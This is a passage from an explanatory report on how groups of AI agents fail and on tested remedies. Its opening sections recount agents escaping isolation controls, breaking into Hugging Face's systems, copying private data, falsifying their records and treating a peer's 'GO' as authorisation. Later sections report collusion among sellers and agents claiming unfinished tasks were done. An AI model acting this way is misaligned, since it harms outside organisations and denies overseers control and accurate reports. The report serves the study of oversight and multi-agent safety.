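
The shared false belief made poisoned agents think they had little to lose by such sacrifices. They assumed that they had already lost their score, and one with a very large budget left wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". In fact, a poisoned agent knew the correct flag and could have passed at once by submitting it.

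It is less clear why the agents helped at all. They may have acted alike because they were copies, or they may have carried over a habit of helping from being trained to cooperate. Not every agent put the group first. The agent that had proposed the notification scripts deleted its own shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

On 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join it. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part, some only briefly. Over the whole incident, agents got around the controls meant to isolate them, entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems, copied private data, and falsified small parts of their own records.

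Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The evidence that agents knew comes largely from scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, so it does not establish that nine in ten did. The appeal to peers resembles conformity in laboratory experiments, but these agents also had a practical reason to join. About a quarter of those classified had an assignment.

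OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover harming an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent accepted this as authorisation, although neither agent had the authority to grant it. This is objective drift in which the new goal came from a peer.

Objections sometimes worked. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the plan. Other agents refused any part in the attack, but the rest carried on without them, much as the consultancy agents had worked around members that objected. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Some saw no way to do so or did not consider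 it their task, and some reported their concerns to the board instead.

### How independent the investigation was

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On the first two, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which contained around 30% of the relevant activity. On the third, OpenAI gave them a set of about 1,300, which covers a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board in the week of the incident. They discovered that agents had falsified records only after receiving this larger set.

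Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models used in the attack. There are signs that these agents shared the attackers' blind spots. One of the attacking agents had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that even the first account might be too harsh, partly because the board had approved the submission. It gave that approval the same weight that the attackers had. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the analysis agents lying, but they say they might have missed it.

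The investigation's independence is open to dispute. OpenAI set the dates it covered, could remove non-public information, limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, and gave feedback on the draft that led to changes in emphasis and tone. It did not pay the investigators but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues write that not wanting to deter other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They worked with transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and they state that the report notes any removal of information important to their conclusions.

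The agreed scope is probably a bigger limitation than the editing. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. On the first question, OpenAI says that in a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and contacted one another without permission, and the training reinforced some of the cheating. That would be objective drift through training, but the outsiders' remit did not include verifying it.

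### Sorting failures in many transcripts

Other researchers collect many ordinary runs and classify what went wrong. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types in three categories. Faults in the system's design or the task's specification made up a little over 40% of the failures, breakdowns between agents roughly a third, and faulty checking or stopping a little over 20%. These are shares of the observed failures, so they do not give the chance that a group will fail. Agreement between human raters was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, the raters had refined the definitions together, and agreement on a label does not prove that it names the cause. For example, a reviewing agent that misses an error might have had poor instructions, a blind spot it shares with the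 agent that made it, or both.

That work concerned teams with a common goal. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) examined agents that serve different principals and cannot see one another's files. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, such as legal work, purchases and contract negotiations, and identified 20 types of failure in four categories: failing to find or use the right peer, relying on a mistaken idea of what others hold, failing to check claims, and acting against one's principal or the rules.

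In one run, the lead agent received quoted website text from a peer and filed a report that claimed "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the four sources itself. It treated one agent's message as four pieces of evidence. In some of the scenarios only one agent could browse the web, so a lead agent might have been unable to check the sources, but it could still have written that it had not checked them.

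Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check a peer's factual claim. Automated labels are weak support for such an absolute finding, because the labelling program could have missed rare exceptions. The agents sometimes repeated a peer's calculation. The Hugging Face attackers also reproduced one another's technical findings before relying on them, so agents may be more willing to rerun a procedure than to question a report.

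Noticing a problem did not always help either. A shopping agent saw that a merchant's claim that it would restock in 18 days conflicted with a warehouse list showing units available, but gave up on the purchase anyway. In a software release, one agent flagged a malicious package and marked it "BLOCK", but the warning could not block the release, and the release engineer shipped the code.

A good overall score, or a test of the final document alone, could hide such failures. In a dispute over poor service, a vendor's agent and a client's agent filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault, and it scored 4 out of 10 for conduct. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements matched on paper but could have been better for at least one side without being worse for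 the other.

Buyers colluded only when the prompt encouraged it, and then some models colluded in almost every market while others consistently refused. In Anthropic's pricing game, by contrast, sellers colluded as soon as they had a private channel. The two studies used different models, markets and sides of the trade, so they do not show which result is typical.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a setting closer to everyday use. The researchers gave the agents email, chat, files and lasting memory, and about twenty people spent two weeks using them or trying to make them misbehave. Unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and some agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't. Because the participants were looking for failures, the cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does in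 ordinary use.

### From one incident to a cause or a rate

The Hugging Face incident shows that a false belief and a bad incentive can lead a large group of agents to carry out an attack that nobody ordered. The timestamps establish an order of events, although the investigators reconstructed many of them. The agents could compute the flag two days before they broke into Hugging Face, so a lack of correct answers cannot explain the attack.

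The incident is much weaker evidence of how often groups of agents do this. Nearly all of the 700 agents that joined ran on one model, and they read the same board, so for estimating frequency they are closer to one observation than to 700 independent ones. The incident also came to light because it damaged an outside company and set off alarms. An investigator may never hear about a group of agents that quietly underpays a bakery's night staff by an hour. Shekkizhar and colleagues make a similar reservation about their 2,500 runs, claiming only that certain failures occur, not how often.

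The transcripts also can't establish which cause was necessary, because impossible tasks, large budgets, a shared store, near-identical agents, training in cooperation and the false belief were all present at once. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined too, so taking part did not require the research model, but agents on the research model had built the board. Separating the causes would require rerunning the evaluation and changing one of them at a time. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

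OpenAI came closest with a later test, in which it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. With these, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. The set-up therefore matters a great deal, but the test changed several things at once and measured a model's tendency, not what a thousand connected agents would do. A simpler experiment would be to tell half the agents exactly how the scorer works and compare how many in each half attack anything.

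## Tests of remedies

A test of a single remedy is easier to interpret than OpenAI's later test on ExploitGym. One of the simplest remedies is to use different models instead of copies of one model.

### Mixing models and choosing among them

On hard multiple-choice questions, Chen compared a vote among three attempts by the best model with a vote among three answers from different models of roughly similar accuracy (74% to 86.5%). The mixed-model vote was more accurate by 2.7 percentage points on average, and it was more accurate in all 60 splits of the data that Chen tested. On competition mathematics, where the models' errors overlap more, the gain was 2.0 points and could be due to chance.

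Chen also tested four routers, which read a question and pick one model to answer it. On a mix of easier questions, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. The most successful router achieved 9% of that possible gain, though the interval for that estimate includes zero. Two others did worse than always using the best model. The fourth, GPT-5-mini, saw a short description of each model's strengths and sent every question to the model that was best overall.

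These results are compatible because a vote uses the models' answers, while a router uses the question to choose a model. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. At least one of them is right 99.2% of the time, but a router that finds no clue in the question can only guess which, so it is right 80% of the time. A majority vote is right 89.6% of the time without having to predict which model is right. The mixed vote also had to beat only repeated attempts by one model, while the routers had to beat the best single model and were tested on easier questions. Chen trained no router on the hard questions, where a perfect one would have gained 12 points.

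A cascade can do better than a router because it can base its choice of model on an attempted answer. Chen had GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 if too few answers agreed. This was 11.4 points more accurate than passing on questions at random for the same cost. When Chen added noise until agreement barely predicted correctness, the advantage nearly disappeared.

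### A test to run before building a router

Chen turns the ceiling of 1 − β into a procedure for buyers:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the system's future work.
2. Have every candidate model answer them, and grade the answers.
3. Count the questions that every model got wrong, and calculate the lower confidence limit of β.
4. Subtract that limit from 100%, then subtract the best single model's accuracy.

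The result is the most that any router, vote or cascade over these models could gain. On the easier mix of 480 questions, the best model missed 37 and all 15 models missed 16, which gives a β of 3.3%. The lower limit on β is 1.9%, so no such system could be right more than 98.1% of the time or gain more than 5.8 points. A buyer who needs a gain of six points to cover the cost of a router can rule one out without further testing.

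The figure of 5.8 is calculated as if the best model's accuracy were exact, although that accuracy comes from the same sample. A more direct measure of the possible gain is the number of questions that the best model missed and some other model got right. There were 21, or 4.4% of the total, and Chen's interval for this share is 2.7% to 6.2%.

Chen describes the procedure as free and needing no labels. However, it is free only if the buyer already has graded answers, and grading them requires labels, which are the correct answers.

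### Separating the evidence

Different models can still make the same mistake if they read the same false document. Suppose three reviewers check the bakery's payslips against one cached copy of the time-clock log, and the bakery pays once two of them approve. If the copy is out of date, all three may approve the same wrong payslip.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes mapping each possible fault to the reviewers it would affect. A stale log, for example, affects everyone who reads it, while a reviewer's own mistake affects only that reviewer. The paper's measure, the structural epistemic cut, is the smallest number of faults that together affect enough reviewers to approve an action.

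| What the reviewers read | Approvals needed | Cut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three read the cached log | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Two read the log, one reads the door records | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Two read the log, one reads the door records | 3 of 3 | 2 |
| One each reads the log, the door records and the rota | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| The same three sources, all exported from one database | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Three read the log, two more have sources of their own | 3 of 5 | 1 |

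Adding reviewers can't raise the cut unless the number of required approvals also rises, because any set of faults that was enough before is still enough. Discovering a hidden shared source, such as the database, can lower the cut but not raise it. He and Yu therefore propose a controller that reconstructs what each reviewer read, treats unknown sources as shared, and refuses an approval if the cut is too low.

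If the map is complete, a bad approval requires at least as many faults as the cut. The cut does not measure how likely those faults are, so three unreliable sources with a cut of 2 could fail more often than one very reliable source with a cut of 1.

In a simulation by He and Yu, three reviewers faced unsafe actions while one source of evidence was faulty. When all three read that source and two approvals were enough, 97.3% of the unsafe actions passed. Giving the reviewers different model labels left the rate at 96.8%, but giving them separate sources lowered it to 6.7%. In most of the cases that still passed, a second reviewer must have made its own mistake. Separate sources also raised the rate of disagreement among reviewers from 26% to 91%, which could alert an operator to a faulty source.

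The simulated reviewers were random draws with error rates that He and Yu had chosen. The results confirm that the program follows the theory, but they don't show how language models react to a false log. The comparison also left out faults in a shared model, so it can't show that separating evidence is generally better than mixing models.

To test real models, He and Yu designed a benchmark of 120 tasks, 80 of them unsafe. In one task, a monitoring service wrongly reports that a database copy is idle, while network records and the database's own status show that people are using it. Each source contains enough information to make a decision. The paper specifies how to run the benchmark but reports no results from language models.

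### A stronger model or a better rule

A company whose agents fail as a group can buy a stronger model or change how the agents share information. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested both remedies on artificial tasks, each built around one kind of failure. Han mainly compared a small model using a rule for sharing information (Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters) with a larger model that had no rule (Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters). Han also tested broken versions of the rules, which kept the procedure but made its signal useless. If the gain had persisted in those versions, the rule could not have caused it.

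| Failure | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents hold different clues | Deal out every clue and collect them in one checked table | Small model with the rule beat the large one by 58 points |
| Invalid records enter a shared pool | Check records before admitting them | 100% right, compared with 0% for repeated reasoning over the unchecked pool |
| Several reports repeat one wrong cue | Check each claim against the exact record | Small model with the rule beat the large one by 68 points |
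| Records go out of date | Maintain one current version | Working rule beat a broken one by 15, 15 and 30 points on three models; only the last was clearly above zero |
| Simulated agents misreport for private gain | Audit 10% of reports and penalise false ones | Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 53.5% |

In the first task, 16 cards each contained a clue about which of 12 answers was correct. The group was right 26% of the time when three workers read two cards each, and every time when four workers covered all 16 cards. A stronger model can reason better about the clues it receives, but it can't deduce a clue that no worker passes on.

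Checking a record's content was much more useful than checking its format. When Han inserted one false record in the correct format, checking against the source gave accuracy 50 points higher than checking the format alone.

Better models did not need some of the rules. On three tasks where the model could work out the missing step from the raw records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rule, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained something, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained a lot. The tasks are artificial, and each contains the failure that its rule repairs. The large gains therefore show that a suitable rule can work, but a company would have to diagnose its own failure before expecting similar gains.

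### First answers, dissent and confidence

Han did not test the rule that agents should answer before seeing one another's answers. The best support for it comes from the experiments on communication, in which chains caused more overlap in errors than debates that began with separate answers. A group loses little by following the rule, since its agents can still talk afterwards.

Protecting dissent is harder. One recommendation from Reid and colleagues is to add a devil's advocate, an agent told to disagree. Such an agent objects whether the majority is right or wrong, so its objections are not evidence of a mistake and can help only by making the others look again. In the AI consultancy, some agents already had real objections, but the others worked around them. Giving every agent a veto would prevent that, but it would also block many correct payslips. If each of 11 agents independently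 objected to 5% of correct payslips, the group would block 43% of them. Having an objection trigger a check of the source would be less disruptive than letting it block the payment.

A group's confidence should also depend on how its members communicated. In the earlier example of 11 agents that would each be right 70% of the time alone, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 11,000 cases if they vote separately, but in about 16% of cases if they vote in turn and follow any lead of two. A program that turns 11 matching votes into a confidence score must therefore account for the voting procedure. This calculation assumes independent errors, so a real group would need a score fitted to its own record.

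### Steering a group back to its task

Agents that pool their facts can still pursue the wrong subtask, so objective drift needs a different remedy. Shen and colleagues, who described the over-strict verifier, added a steering agent to a search team with five roles. The steering agent sees the overall goal and the messages between agents. For each message, it first decides quickly, yes or no, whether stepping in would change the outcome. If yes, it reasons at more length, then adds a note or sends the message back for another try.

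To train it, the researchers stopped runs partway, tried several interventions from the same point, and compared the final answers with those from runs that continued without intervention. They did not change the searching agents' models.

| Steering | Average score | Turns per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at about a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 13.5 |
| Trained, at about a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 10.4 |
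| Untrained, at every message | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at every message | 47.8 | 11.9 |

The F1 score measures how well the words of an answer match the reference answer, with a maximum of 100. An untrained supervisor made the team slower and less accurate. A trained supervisor raised the score by 5.3 points but added about three turns per task, plus the computing for the supervisor.

The effect differed by type of question. Using the trained supervisor at every message raised the score by about 10.6 points on the four sets of questions that require several linked searches, but lowered it by about 1.6 points on the three sets that require only one. This fits the idea that steering corrects drift, since a short task gives agents less opportunity to drift.

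However, Shen and colleagues measured answers rather than drift, so the supervisor might have helped by supplying good ideas. In their experiments with a single searcher, the supervisor ran on a stronger model than the searcher. They partly controlled for this by using the same supervisor model, with similar training, to plan the search beforehand or check the result afterwards. Planning gained 3.2 points, checking gained 2.2, and steering during the search gained 6.7. They report no such comparison for the team.

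### Penalties for collusion

A steering agent needs an agreed goal, which competing sellers don't have. In a companion paper to *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) tested whether published penalties could keep such sellers from colluding. In the test, a form of Cournot competition, two firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell, and the price of each product fell as its total supply rose. The firms can collude without communicating by dividing the market, so that each sells mostly products the other doesn't.

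The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs in each. In the first, sellers had no rule against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it. In the third, a public document listed the permitted states, the penalties and the ways to regain good standing. One program looked for evidence of collusion in the market results, and another applied the penalties and logged them. Neither program changed the sellers' decisions.

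Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule and in 5.6% of runs with penalties. A written ban alone did not reliably reduce it. Some of the six pairings combined models from different providers, so the result does not come only from pairing copies of the same model.

The theory of repeated competition suggests why penalties matter. In the simpler model where sellers set prices, let f be the expected penalty per period for keeping the price high. Each colluding seller then earns 1/n − f per period, and the condition for collusion becomes

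δ ≥ 1 − 1/n + f.

For two sellers, a penalty of 3 with a 10% chance of detection makes f equal to 0.3 and raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.8. If f reaches 0.5, collusion no longer pays at any discount factor. An unenforced ban leaves f at zero, as does a severe penalty for an offence that nobody can detect. In Han's simulation with programmed agents, penalties had exactly zero effect when audits could not identify false reports. When Han put language models in the same position, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so there were no false reports for penalties to reduce.

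In the Cournot experiment, the enforcement program and the collusion score both use market results, so sellers that learned to spread their sales just enough to avoid a penalty might also get a better score. The prices buyers pay would be a useful separate check. The remedy also requires someone with authority over both sellers. A company has that authority over its own agents but not over a competitor's.

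### What the Australian report recommends

Reid and colleagues' 2026 report for the Australian government draws on published research and consultation with practitioners. It recommends controls but does not test them. The table covers controls for agents that all belong to one organisation.

| Recommended control | Closest test | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use different models in a vote | Chen found a gain of 2.7 points at similar quality | Tested, small gain |
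| Use different prompts | Huang and colleagues found that prompt style barely affected the overlap in errors | Tested indirectly, little effect |
| Hide other agents' first answers | Comparisons of debates and chains | Tested indirectly |
| Pass information in fixed fields | Han found that checking format alone let false content through | Mostly expert judgement |
| Check shared facts against an outside source | Han's checks against original records | Tested on artificial tasks |
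| Check the result against the original task | Shen and colleagues found a loss of 1.1 points untrained and a gain of 2.2 trained | Tested on a single agent |
| Narrow permissions at each delegation and ask for authorisation again before each sensitive action | No measured effect on groups of agents | Expert judgement and security practice |

Fixed fields may still be worthwhile for catching missing information, which Han's test did not cover. Reid and colleagues describe a travel assistant that passes on a request for a flight to Sydney without a departure airport. In free text, the booking agent overlooks the gap and guesses, whereas an empty field in a form lets it stop and ask. Catching false information still requires checking the source.

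A control that rests on expert judgement can still be worth considering. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent accepted another agent's "GO" as authorisation. A fresh check with a person could have prevented this. But one incident can't show how often the check would help or how much work it would delay.

The report also describes a case where mixing models was not enough. In AI Village, a public experiment with agents from several companies, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents searched for it for four days while people told them it was imaginary. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. A label would have shown that an agent created this file without a source, although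 the other agents would still have had to read and believe the label.

### What the remedies cost

Adding a different model can make a vote worse if the new model is weak. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and two others 70%, with independent errors. A majority vote of the three is right only 88.9% of the time, because the weaker two can outvote the best. Across all 455 possible trios of Chen's 15 models, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member on the hard questions and 2 points less accurate on the easier ones.

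Weighting the votes limits this damage. For independent voters on a yes-or-no question, the best weight for a voter that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The strong model then gets a weight of 2.94 and each weak one 0.85, so the two weak models together cannot outvote it. The group is as accurate as the strong model alone, but the buyer has also paid for two models that don't affect the result.

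Separating evidence can also leave a reviewer with too little to reach a decision. Each source in He and Yu's benchmark is enough on its own, but a reviewer checking a bakery worker's payslip might have only door records, which show when the worker left but not whether the last half-hour was an unpaid break. When no single source is enough, reviewers have to pool their facts, which most of the models in Anthropic's hidden-profile test did badly. Reviewers can give separate verdicts first and share evidence afterwards, which keeps some independence but takes another round.

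A rule that every agent follows can cause shared errors. Suppose the bakery's three reviewers use separate records, but one program first removes invalid entries from all of them. On the night the clocks go back, a worker starts a break at 02:30 and ends it an hour later, again at 02:30. If the program treats entries with the same time as duplicates, it would delete a true entry before any reviewer saw it. In the steering experiment, which measured a similar risk, one untrained supervisor at every message lowered the whole team's score by 7.1 points.

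On He and Yu's map, the program counts as another fault that reaches every reviewer, so it lowers the cut from 2 to 1. Raising the cut again under the two-of-three rule would require a separate program for each reviewer. Even then, all three programs could delete the same entry if programmers wrote them from one specification that omitted the clock change.
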